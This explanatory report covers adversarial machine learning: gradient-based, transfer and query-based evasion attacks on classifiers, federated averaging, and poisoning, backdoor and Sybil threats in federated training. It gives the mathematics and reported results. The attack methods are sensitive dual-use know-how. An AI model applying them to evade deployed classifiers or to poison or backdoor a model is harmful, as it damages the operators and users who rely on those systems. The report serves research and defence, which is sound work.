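# Evasion attacks on deployed classifiers, and Byzantine and Sybil attacks in federated learning

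## Classifiers, federated training and where an attacker can act

A classifier is a trained model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email as spam or not spam, a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object, or a file as malicious or harmless. Many classifiers are used where somebody gains from their mistakes, as a spammer does when a filter lets a message through. The study of deliberate attacks on such models is called adversarial machine learning, and it is older than the current generation of neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first attacks on the inputs of linear spam filters to 2004. The first known attack on training data followed in 2006, against a system that generated signatures for detecting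 computer worms.

An attacker can target a classifier at two stages. After training, the attacker can alter an input so that the classifier gets it wrong. This is called evasion, and the altered input is called an adversarial example. During training, the attacker can corrupt what the classifier learns, which is called poisoning. Poisoning used to require access to a central store of training data. Federated learning, which researchers at Google proposed in 2016, gives attackers a more direct route because much of the training runs on participants' machines, and a central server builds the model from whatever those machines send back.

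### One loss, two gradients

A classifier is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, the parameters $w$, often millions of them. Given an input $x$, it computes a score for each class, converts the scores into probabilities and outputs the most probable class. Training needs a measure of how wrong the model is on an example whose true class $y$ the trainer already knows. That measure is the loss, $\ell(x, y; w)$. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class: zero when that probability is 1, and growing without limit as it falls towards 0. To train is to look for parameters that make the average loss over all $n$ training examples small:

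$$\min_w f(w), \qquad f(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; w).$$

The search uses the gradient $\nabla_w \ell$, which lists the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter. A small enough step against the gradient lowers the loss. Computing the gradient over every example at each step would be slow, so stochastic gradient descent (SGD) draws a small random batch $b$, computes the gradient of the average loss on that batch, and updates the parameters by $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla_w \ell(w; b)$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. It then repeats the process with a new batch. Each batch gives a noisy estimate of the full gradient that is correct on average.

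One can also hold $w$ fixed and differentiate the same loss with respect to the input, which gives a gradient $\nabla_x \ell$ with one entry per pixel (or whatever the input consists of). Lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania contrast the trainer, who changes $w$ to make the loss small, with the attacker, who looks for a perturbation $\delta$, within a fixed bound, that makes $\ell(x + \delta, y; w)$ large. Without the bound, the attacker could simply swap one picture for another. Lecture notes from MIT give the standard illustration, in which a classifier labels a photograph of a pig as an airliner once it contains added noise too faint for a person to see.

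A small example shows how similar the two operations are. Take a classifier with two classes and two input features, which gives the true class the probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-w \cdot x})$. Let $w = (2, -1)$ and $x = (1, 1)$. The score $w \cdot x$ is 1, so $p$ is 0.73, the classifier is right, and the loss is 0.31. The gradients are $\nabla_w \ell = (p - 1)x = (-0.27, -0.27)$ and $\nabla_x \ell = (p - 1)w = (-0.54, 0.27)$. One training step with $\eta = 1$ moves the parameters to $(2.27, -0.73)$ and raises the probability of the true class to 0.82. A step on the input instead, with the original parameters and the same $\eta$ but in the opposite direction relative to the gradient, moves $x$ to $(0.46, 1.27)$. The probability drops to 0.41, and the classifier is now wrong even though its parameters have not changed. The attacker's gradient contains $w$, so computing it exactly requires knowing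 the parameters. Much of the literature on evasion concerns what an attacker can do without them.

### One round of federated averaging

The best training data for a phone keyboard is what people type on their phones, but that includes passwords and private messages. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) addresses this privacy problem by leaving the data on the phones and sending the model to them instead. The participants are called clients, and the method is called federated averaging.

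At the start of round $t$ the server holds the current parameters $w_t$. It samples a set $S_t$ of clients from those available; a phone, for instance, might qualify only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi. The server sends each sampled client $w_t$ and a training program. Client $k$, which has $n_k$ examples of its own, starts from $w_t$ and runs SGD on them, making $E$ passes over its data in batches of size $B$. That is about $E n_k / B$ steps, and it leaves the client with parameters $w_{t+1}^k$. The client returns these, or equivalently the change $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, which is its update. The server then takes a mean in which each client counts in proportion to its data:

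$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{N_t}\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_{k \in S_t} \frac{n_k}{N_t}\, \Delta_k, \qquad N_t = \sum_{k \in S_t} n_k.$$

Suppose three clients with 100, 300 and 600 examples propose changing a parameter by $+0.2$, $+0.1$ and $-0.1$. The server weights each proposal by the client's share of the examples, changes the parameter by $0.02 + 0.03 - 0.06 = -0.01$, and begins the next round. The function that combines the clients' updates is called the aggregation rule, and the weighted mean used here is one of the simplest.

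If every client takes part and makes a single step on its whole dataset, the procedure is ordinary gradient descent on the pooled data. With more local steps this is no longer true, and it isn't obvious that averaging the clients' models should work. McMahan and colleagues found that when they trained two digit-recognition networks from different random starting points, the average of the two was a bad model. When both networks started from the same point, the average was better than either, and in federated averaging all clients start each round from the same model. Taking more local steps also greatly reduced communication. To reach 99% accuracy on handwritten digits, a convolutional network needed 626 rounds with one local step per round and 20 rounds with 300. When most clients held examples of only two digits, the same change reduced the number of rounds by less, from 483 to 229. Such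 differences between honest clients, known as heterogeneity, are normal in federated learning, and they make it harder to tell an unusual client from a dishonest one.

The formula does not account for whether $\Delta_k$ came from SGD on real data, or from any data at all. The server cannot check this by repeating the client's computation, because the method is designed to keep the client's data away from the server.

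The effect of one dishonest client depends heavily on who the clients are. In cross-silo federated learning they are organisations such as hospitals or banks, usually fewer than a hundred of them (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022, *Cross-Silo Federated Learning*). Their clients run in data centres, the server can identify each one, and most take part in every round. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (Wang, Charles and colleagues, 2021) lists the drug-discovery consortium MELLODDY among the users of federated learning in medicine. Cross-device learning runs on phones and similar hardware, as in Google's Gboard and Apple's QuickType keyboards. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives typical sizes for this setting of a million to ten billion devices in the population, 50 to 5,000 devices in any one round, and 500 to 10,000 rounds. The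 server generally has no lasting identifier for a device, and a device may never take part more than once.

These are order-of-magnitude figures, several years old and drawn largely from experience at Google, but they allow a rough comparison. One bank among ten equal partners supplies a tenth of every average. If each of 1,000 rounds samples 1,000 phones from a population of a million, a phone can expect to take part once, supplying a thousandth of that round's average. To match the bank's share, an attacker would need to control about 100,000 of the phones or imitate that many with Sybil identities (many identities under one party's control).

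### Goals, knowledge and capabilities

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks on predictive models by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, access and knowledge.

It borrows its three categories of attack goal from ordinary computer security. An attack on availability makes the model useless to everybody. An attack on integrity makes it produce the outputs the attacker wants, perhaps on a single input. An attack on privacy tries to extract the training data or the model itself, which is a separate subject. A large fall in accuracy shows up in routine monitoring, but a model that errs only on the attacker's chosen inputs can keep its usual accuracy on everything else and so may escape notice. Avent and colleagues point out that attacks on availability and integrity can overlap, because an attack on one particular feature becomes an attack on the whole model if every test input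 has that feature.

Research on evasion and research on federated learning use the word "targeted" differently. In evasion, a targeted attack makes the classifier assign an input to a class the attacker has chosen, while an untargeted attack only has to produce any wrong class. In federated learning, a targeted attack makes the model fail on chosen inputs, while an untargeted attack degrades its overall performance.

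An attacker's knowledge can range from white-box to black-box. NIST's white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, the architecture, the training settings and any defence. An attack designed around the defence is called an adaptive attack. For evasion, the parameters matter most because they suffice to compute $\nabla_x \ell$. A black-box attacker may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs, but has little or no other information. A gray-box attacker falls between the two and might, for example, know the architecture but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues call the white-box assumption very strong and defend it as a way to test a system against the worst case. The assumption is much more realistic in federated learning, because the server sends $w_t$ to every client it samples. A client that took part only once still has an out-of-date copy,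 which Avent and colleagues call "stale whitebox" access.

NIST lists six attacker capabilities. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the test inputs or the learning algorithm's source code, or may have only query access. The sixth, "label limit", is a restriction, because the attacker can supply training examples but cannot choose their labels. This happens, for example, when anti-virus software labels submitted files as malware or benign.

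| Attack | What the attacker alters | Must interfere with training? | Must alter test inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | An input to the finished classifier | No | Yes |
| Data poisoning | Training examples or their labels | Yes | No |
| Model poisoning | The parameters, or the updates sent to the server | Yes | No |
| Backdoor with a trigger | Training data or updates, and later the input that carries the trigger | Yes | Yes |
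| Semantic backdoor | Training data or updates | Yes | No |

The last two rows qualify NIST's description of backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that need control of both training and test data. That description fits the classic design, in which the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and gives them a false label. The classifier learns to associate the patch with that label and later applies the label to any image bearing the patch. But Avent and colleagues describe a variant, due to Bagdasaryan and colleagues, in which malicious updates train an image classifier to label green cars as birds. Any photograph of a green car then triggers the backdoor, so the attacker doesn't need to control test data.

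Vassilev and colleagues document both evasion and data poisoning outside the laboratory. In one poisoning case, someone submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to the threat-intelligence service VirusTotal until it misclassified the family. In another, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter. Both systems kept learning from what the public sent them, but neither case involved federated learning.

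Within federated learning, data poisoning is a special case of model poisoning, because a client that trains on false data ends up sending a false update. Avent and colleagues conjecture that falsifying updates directly is strictly more powerful than poisoning data, though they knew of no proof. A defence that withstands arbitrary updates also withstands poisoned data, but it may guard against more than most attackers can do. Feeding a phone false data is easier than taking over the software that computes its update, so many more people could be capable of it.

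The general taxonomy also leaves out some attacker capabilities that matter when training is spread over many rounds and machines. Avent and colleagues ask how often the attacker takes part, whether malicious clients can coordinate, and whether they can change tactics during training. The harshest assumption on all three counts is that malicious clients are Byzantine, meaning they may send anything.

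Evasion and model poisoning therefore give an attacker very different kinds of control. An evasion attacker can change only the inputs to a finished model. A poisoning attacker helps train the model, but is one contributor among many and cannot control the updates the others send.

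## Adversarial examples when the attacker knows the model

A white-box attacker can compute $\nabla_x \ell$ exactly, so the remaining questions are how far the input may move and how best to use the gradient within that limit.

### Definition and budget

Write $C(x)$ for the class that the classifier assigns to $x$ and $C^*(x)$ for the true class. Start from an input $x$ that the classifier gets right, and fix a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest change the attacker may make. An adversarial example is an input $x' = x + \delta$ with

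$$\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon, \qquad C^*(x') = C^*(x), \qquad C(x') \ne C^*(x).$$

This is the untargeted version. For a targeted attack on class $t$, the last condition becomes $C(x') = t$. Some targets are much harder to reach than others, so *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports separate results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target.

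The norm $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change, and most papers use $p = 0$, $2$ or $\infty$. The $\ell_0$ norm counts the coordinates that differ (for an image, usually the pixels). The $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean length, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, which can stay small when many pixels change slightly. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so an $\ell_\infty$ budget lets the attacker alter every pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. None of the three matches human judgement of similarity well. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the left can produce a large change in all three norms, though a viewer would hardly notice.

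The definition excludes ordinary errors, such as those that a classifier with 80% accuracy makes on a fifth of its unperturbed test inputs.

Random noise does far less damage than adversarial perturbations of the same size. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which coined the term "adversarial example", compared the two on handwritten digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. Adversarial perturbations with an average size of 0.058 per pixel made a small network misclassify every image. Gaussian noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same network, and noise of size 0.3 caused errors on 5% of images. In another of the paper's tests, accuracy was still 51% with noise so heavy that a person could barely read the digits.

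No formula can check the condition $C^*(x') = C^*(x)$, so researchers mostly choose a small $\varepsilon$ and assume that the true class stays the same. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) points out that this assumption fails if the budget is too large. An attacker who can change every pixel by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any image into the same uniform grey. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 0.7$. No classifier could achieve that against an attacker who used the budget well, so the figure reflected a weak attack.

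### Why small changes add up

Take a linear classifier with 1,000 input coordinates, which decides between two classes by the sign of a score $s(x) = w \cdot x + b$. Every weight is either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, and the input in question scores $+0.5$. The attacker may move each coordinate by 0.1. A perturbation $\delta$ shifts the score by exactly $w \cdot \delta$, so the most damaging choice moves each coordinate against the sign of its weight:

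$$w \cdot \delta = -\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^{1000} |w_i| = -0.1 \times 1000 \times 0.01 = -1.0.$$

The score drops from $0.5$ to $-0.5$, which puts the input on the wrong side of the decision boundary. If the signs are random instead, each coordinate contributes $+0.001$ or $-0.001$ and most of the contributions cancel. The total shift then has a standard deviation of $0.001 \times \sqrt{1000}$, or about 0.03, so flipping the class would take a shift about 16 standard deviations from the mean.

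The choice of norm changes which perturbations are cheap, as the same classifier illustrates.

| Norm | Smallest budget that flips the class | Perturbation that achieves it |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_\infty$ | just over 0.05 | every coordinate moves by the same amount |
| $\ell_2$ | just over 1.58 | a step straight against $w$ |
| $\ell_0$ | 51 coordinates | each of the 51 moves by a full unit, if its range permits |

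Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give the general form of this argument. With $n$ coordinates and weights of average size $m$, the aligned shift is $\varepsilon m n$, while random signs give roughly $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$. The attacker's advantage over noise grows as $\sqrt{n}$, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates. (The absolute shift grows with $n$ only if the weights don't shrink as coordinates are added.) They also tested this on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% at $\varepsilon = 0.25$. They justify this budget on the grounds that the digits are nearly black and white and remain easy to read.

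The linear spam filters that researchers attacked from 2004 on work the same way. They give each word a weight, so a spammer gains most by disguising the words that count most heavily against the message or adding words that count in its favour. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) recounts how Dalvi and colleagues and other early researchers showed that a limited number of well-chosen changes could get an email past these filters.

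### Gradient-based attacks

In a nonlinear classifier the gradient differs from point to point, and one fixed direction may not be enough. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, a paper first presented in 2013, dealt with this by descending step by step. Their classifiers label a file malicious when a score $g(x)$ is zero or more. Starting from a malicious file $x_0$, the attack solves

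$$\min_x \; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x_0) \le d_{\max},$$

where $d$ is a distance suited to the application. Each step moves $x$ a little against the gradient of $g$, and if the result lies too far from $x_0$, the attack projects it back to the edge of the permitted region. It does not stop once $g$ dips below zero, because the defender could defeat a bare crossing by shifting the threshold slightly.

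The descent can also end on a plateau far from any training data, where training has not constrained $g$ and the score may still be positive. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a "mimicry" term to the objective, which rewards closeness to known legitimate files. This term makes evasion more likely but may require more changes. The method applied to support vector machines with curved boundaries and to neural networks, whereas earlier attacks had covered only linear classifiers and a limited class of others. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) reports that in Biggio and colleagues' tests on detectors of malicious PDF files, adding fewer than ten keywords was enough to evade a linear detector, and the nonlinear detectors were also vulnerable.

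Szegedy and colleagues turned the problem around. Biggio's attack fixes the distance and looks for the most confident mistake; theirs fixes the mistake and looks for the shortest distance:

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) = t, \quad x + \delta \in [0,1]^n.$$

An optimiser cannot easily handle the constraint $C(x+\delta) = t$, because the output class changes in jumps. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" replaced the constraint with a penalty. It used L-BFGS, an algorithm that estimates curvature from successive gradients, to minimise $c\,\|\delta\|_2 + \ell(x+\delta, t; w)$, and searched over the constant $c$ for the closest image that the network assigned to $t$. The attack found a hard-to-see perturbation for every sample tried on every network studied. On the image classifier AlexNet, for example, it caused assorted photographs to be labelled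 as ostriches. But the search over $c$ required solving a series of optimisation problems for each image.

Goodfellow and colleagues reduced the cost to a single gradient. Their fast gradient sign method treats the loss as linear around $x$ and takes the step that would be optimal if it were:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \ell(x, y; w)\right).$$

For a targeted attack, the attacker subtracts the sign of the gradient for the loss on class $t$. The calculation is the same as in the 1,000-coordinate example, with the gradient in place of the weights. At $\varepsilon = 0.25$, the method made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ gave an error rate of 87%. Training the digit network on images with random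 noise of the same maximum size hardly helped, as its error rate under attack was 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

A single step overlooks any curvature in the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\!\left(x^k + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x \ell(x^k, y; w)\right)\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ projects onto the permitted region. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the projection clips each coordinate to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Kurakin and colleagues had already proposed repeating the gradient-sign step. Mądry and colleagues started from a random point inside the region, with optional restarts from other points, and studied how reliably the procedure found adversarial inputs.

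Mądry and colleagues compared the attacks on a CIFAR-10 network they had trained to resist them, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a specified attack and budget, was 56.1% against the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty steps. Each figure is an upper bound on the network's accuracy against the best possible attack within that budget, since a stronger attack can only lower it. To check whether PGD was missing perturbations with a much higher loss, they ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The runs ended at many different perturbations, but the final losses were very similar, with no outliers. They conjecture that no attack relying on gradients alone will do much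 better. The evidence supports PGD as a standard test, though it can't rule out a rare and much worse input that gradient steps seldom reach.

Carlini and Wagner returned to the search for the smallest perturbation and asked why earlier versions had been inefficient. Their attack solves

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_p + c \, f(x + \delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\!\left(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t, \; -\kappa\right),$$

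with $x + \delta$ kept inside the valid range (for $p = 2$ they square the norm). The numbers $Z(x')_i$ are the logits, the class scores before the network converts them to probabilities. If the target class has a logit of 2 and its strongest rival has 5, then $f$ is 3, and the optimiser has a reason to close the gap. Once the target leads by $\kappa$, $f$ stops falling and only the distance is left to reduce. Setting $\kappa$ above zero yields a more confident mistake at the price of a larger perturbation.

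Much of the improvement came from the choice of $f$. Carlini and Wagner tested seven candidates on 1,000 cases. With random targets, the version built on logits succeeded every time, while the same formula built on probabilities succeeded in 44% of cases. When a network is nearly certain of its answer, small changes in the input hardly affect its output probabilities. For one probability-based objective, the average gradient was about $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $1/2$ at the nearest adversarial example. A constant $c$ large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later, when the $f$ term overwhelms the distance term.

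They also removed the constraint on pixel values by writing each pixel as $\frac{1}{2}(\tanh(v_i) + 1)$, which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimising over $v$. Because $\ell_0$ has no useful gradient, they ran the $\ell_2$ attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that mattered least. The perturbations could be so small that rounding pixels to whole brightness levels might undo them, so the attack includes a step to repair them. Changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel made the ImageNet classifier Inception v3 misclassify images. The attacks also succeeded on every image against a defence that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

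### Why such inputs exist

These methods find adversarial examples but don't explain why a classifier that does well on ordinary test data has them. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that no explanation is widely accepted. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples lie in low-probability "pockets" scattered through the input space, which random sampling would almost never hit. Others attributed the pockets to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

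Goodfellow and colleagues argued the opposite, that networks are too linear. They combined the arithmetic above, in which many tiny aligned changes add up to a large one, with the claim that engineers build networks from nearly linear parts because those are easy to train. If both premises hold, one step along the gradient should usually be enough, and adversarial examples should fill broad regions rather than pockets. The success of the fast gradient sign method fits this. So does their plot of one digit as it moved along the attack direction, where the logits followed nearly straight lines and the wrong class persisted over a wide range. Carlini and Wagner found the same pattern on the straight path from an image to its adversarial version, where the target's logit rose almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9.

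Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a very different kind of network, whose units respond only to inputs near particular points. It still misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. These networks generalise poorly, which is partly why few people use them.

Linearity doesn't fully explain adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient, and the match with the gradient weakened as the perturbation budget grew. The ten-point gap between one-step and twenty-step attacks on their CIFAR-10 network also shows that the loss was not linear across the whole budget. The linearity argument also takes the weights as given, so it doesn't explain why training produces weights that an attacker can exploit so easily.

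Related theories attribute adversarial examples to high dimension itself. In a space with many dimensions, most of a region's volume can lie close to its boundary, so under certain assumptions about the data, nearly every input has a misclassified neighbour. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) tested this idea empirically and found that adversarial examples became easier to construct as the number of input dimensions rose. It leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) argues that the set of inputs a network assigns to a class has too many dimensions, and that removing adversarial examples might require lowering that number.

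Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, look to the data instead. They define a feature as any function $f$ from inputs to real numbers, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

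$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature predicts the label on clean inputs but not on adversarially perturbed ones. The argument has three premises: real datasets contain such features; ordinary training uses whatever predicts the label, robust or not; and an attacker can reverse the non-robust features within the perturbation budget.

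A small example with invented numbers, loosely based on the Gaussian model that Ilyas and colleagues analyse, shows how this works. Suppose an input has two independent measurements. The first averages $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so it varies much less but separates the classes better. The most accurate classifier gives the second measurement 40 times the weight of the first and is right 98.7% of the time. An attacker who can shift each measurement by 0.2 barely affects the first but can move the second all the way to the other class's average, which reduces accuracy to 7.6%. A classifier that used only the first measurement would be right 84% of the time before the attack and 79% after it. The more accurate classifier is vulnerable because it relies mostly on a difference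 between the classes that is real but small enough for the attacker to reverse.

To test whether image datasets contain such regularities, Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose a class $t$, perturbed the image until an ordinary network assigned it to $t$, and labelled it $t$. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled, because a picture of a dog might carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on this set and tested it on unaltered, correctly labelled images. With $t$ chosen at random, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 63.3%, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training. The perturbations must therefore have contained information that also predicts the classes of real images.

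In a second experiment, they tried to remove non-robust features by building training images that preserved only the features a network trained to resist attacks had extracted from the originals. Ordinary training on these images produced a classifier with substantial robust accuracy, while the same training on images built from an ordinary network's features produced one with almost none. This result also counts against the simplest versions of the linear and high-dimensional accounts, because robustness changed although the number of pixels and the training method stayed the same.

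Goh, one of several researchers who responded in the journal *Distill*, showed that in the random version of the mislabelling experiment, traces of robust features leak into the new training set and account for a small part of the accuracy. Leakage is unlikely to explain the rest, because accuracy was still 43.7% in a variant where $t$ depended on the original class in a fixed way, so that all dogs became cats, for example. In that variant, any leaked robust features would have favoured the wrong class on the test set.

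Nakkiran's objection was more damaging to any claim that non-robust features explain all adversarial examples. He constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn a good classifier, so at least some do not exploit useful features. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that non-robust features are one sufficient cause. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the initial sceptics ended up replicating and extending the experimental findings. The remaining dispute was over whether non-robust features are real aspects of the world or artefacts.

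Gorton and Lewis propose that adversarial examples exploit superposition, in which a layer with $n$ dimensions represents more than $n$ features. A layer can do this if few features are active at once. The features' directions cannot all be at right angles to each other, so activating one slightly activates others. This interference is small on normal inputs, but an attacker can activate many interfering features a little each. The effects add up on a single target feature, much as the 1,000 small changes added up in the linear classifier.

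They tested this in toy networks that squeeze 100 features into 20 dimensions. Making the features sparser increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it, apart from a dip where features paired off in opposite directions. Training the same networks on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a real image classifier, they could test only whether robustness training reduces superposition, and only indirectly. Versions trained to be more robust had internal activations that were easier to break down into separate features, which they take as a sign of less superposition. Establishing the causal claim would require reducing superposition in a real network and seeing robustness improve, which nobody has done yet.

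*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this account with the previous one. It argues that training on adversarial examples makes a network abandon non-robust features, which reduces superposition because the network has fewer features to represent. On synthetic data, where it was known in advance which features were robust, the network dropped exactly the non-robust ones. If the same holds in real networks, Ilyas and colleagues' theory would predict the ResNet18 result, and that result gives little independent evidence that superposition causes the vulnerability.

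## Evasion by transfer and by queries

An attacker who doesn't know a classifier's parameters can use another model's gradient to compute a perturbation and hope that it fools both models. If the classifier answers queries, the attacker can also submit inputs and work out from the answers which way to change the input.

### Attacking a surrogate

A surrogate is a model that stands in for the target. An attacker might download one, train one on similar data, or train one to imitate the target. Clients in federated learning receive a model close to the deployed one. The attacker runs a gradient-based attack on the surrogate and submits the adversarial example to the target. If the target also misclassifies it, the example has transferred. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports transfer even between models trained by quite different techniques.

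Training a good surrogate used to take a large labelled dataset. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, obtained the labels from the target instead. Their attacker starts with a small set of inputs $S_0$, asks the target to label them, trains a surrogate $F$ on the result, and then enlarges the set:

$$S_{\rho+1} = S_\rho \cup \left\{\, x + \lambda \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x F_{O(x)}(x)\right) : x \in S_\rho \right\}.$$

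Here $O(x)$ is the label that the target gave to $x$, $F_{O(x)}$ is the surrogate's output for that class, and $\lambda$ is a step size. Each new input is shifted from $x$ in a direction that changes the surrogate's output quickly, so its label helps locate the target's decision boundary. When the researchers chose new inputs using random noise, the surrogates failed to learn. The set doubles each round, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds.

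The researchers tried this on digit classifiers that they had trained through the online services of MetaMind, Amazon and Google, which kept the architecture and parameters hidden. One surrogate for the MetaMind model started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad. It reached only 67% accuracy, but at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ the MetaMind model misclassified 78.7% of the adversarial digits made with it. Starting from 150 images from the standard test set raised the misclassification rate to 84.2%. Against the Amazon and Google models, a surrogate trained with 800 queries gave misclassification rates of 96.2% and 88.9%.

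These figures are weak evidence about commercial classifiers in general, because the services supplied the training software and the researchers supplied the data. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) distinguishes this kind of service from a ready-made one such as Google's Cloud Vision, which Google trained on its own images. Handwritten digits are also an easy case. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) observed in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that nobody had yet shown the method to work on more varied photographs.

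### Why transfer works, and when it fails

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, define transferability as the target's loss on an example made with the surrogate. Let $g$ be the target's input gradient and $\hat g$ the surrogate's. Under an $\ell_2$ budget, and treating both losses as linear, the best attack on the surrogate is a step of length $\varepsilon$ along $\hat g$. It raises the target's loss by

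$$\Delta \ell = \varepsilon\, \frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \varepsilon \,\|g\|_2 \cos\theta \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\|g\|_2,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker achieves the right-hand side. The damage therefore depends on how steep the target's loss is and on how well the gradients align.

In the previous section, an attacker who knew the true weights of the 1,000-coordinate linear classifier could flip the class with an $\ell_\infty$ budget just over 0.05. If the attacker instead uses a surrogate with the right sign for only 750 of the weights, 750 changes help and 250 hurt. Half of the effect remains, so the attack needs a budget just over 0.1. A mediocre surrogate therefore requires a larger perturbation but does not prevent the attack. Papernot and colleagues similarly found no strong link between a surrogate's accuracy and how well its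 adversarial examples transferred.

Demontis and colleagues add a third factor, which is how much the surrogate's loss would change if the attacker retrained it on a different sample of the same data. If it would change a lot, the attack may exploit a quirk of that one surrogate. Simpler surrogates, whose training penalises large weights, vary less. In tests on handwritten 8s and 9s, attacks made with simpler surrogates transferred better on average, even with a fifth of the training data and no queries to the target. Tests on Android malware, where the attacker could add features to an app but not remove them, gave similar results. These attacks needed larger perturbations, however. The neural networks in the tests also had only two small hidden layers, so the advice to use a simple surrogate may not carry over to large image classifiers.

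Transfer can fail badly against a target trained on adversarial examples. When Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier this way at $\varepsilon = 0.3$, only 1.3% of the surrogate's examples fooled it at the same budget. When they trained at $\varepsilon = 0.15$ and attacked at 0.3, the surrogate's examples succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 10.1% for a single step along the target's own gradient. The training had left errors a little further from the inputs, and the surrogate's gradient pointed towards them more reliably than the target's did.

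### Estimating the gradient from scores

Some classifiers return a confidence value for each class along with the label. *ZOO* (2017) uses these values to estimate the target's gradient directly, without a surrogate. If $f$ is a loss computed from the returned scores and $e_i$ is a unit change to coordinate $i$, then for a small $h$

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}.$$

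For the two-feature classifier with $w = (2, -1)$ and $x = (1, 1)$ from the start of this report, raising the first feature by 0.01 gives a loss of 0.3079, and lowering it by 0.01 gives 0.3187. The difference divided by 0.02 is $-0.54$, which matches the exact gradient entry. The attacker can make this estimate with two queries and without knowing $w$.

The number of queries grows with the number of coordinates. A colour image of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 coordinates, so estimating one full gradient takes 240,000 queries, as *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calculates, and twenty steps of projected gradient descent would take 4.8 million. *ZOO* needs fewer queries because it updates a random selection of coordinates at a time. Later score-based attacks such as SimBA and the Square Attack try a random change and keep it if it moves the scores towards the attacker's goal, without estimating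 a gradient.

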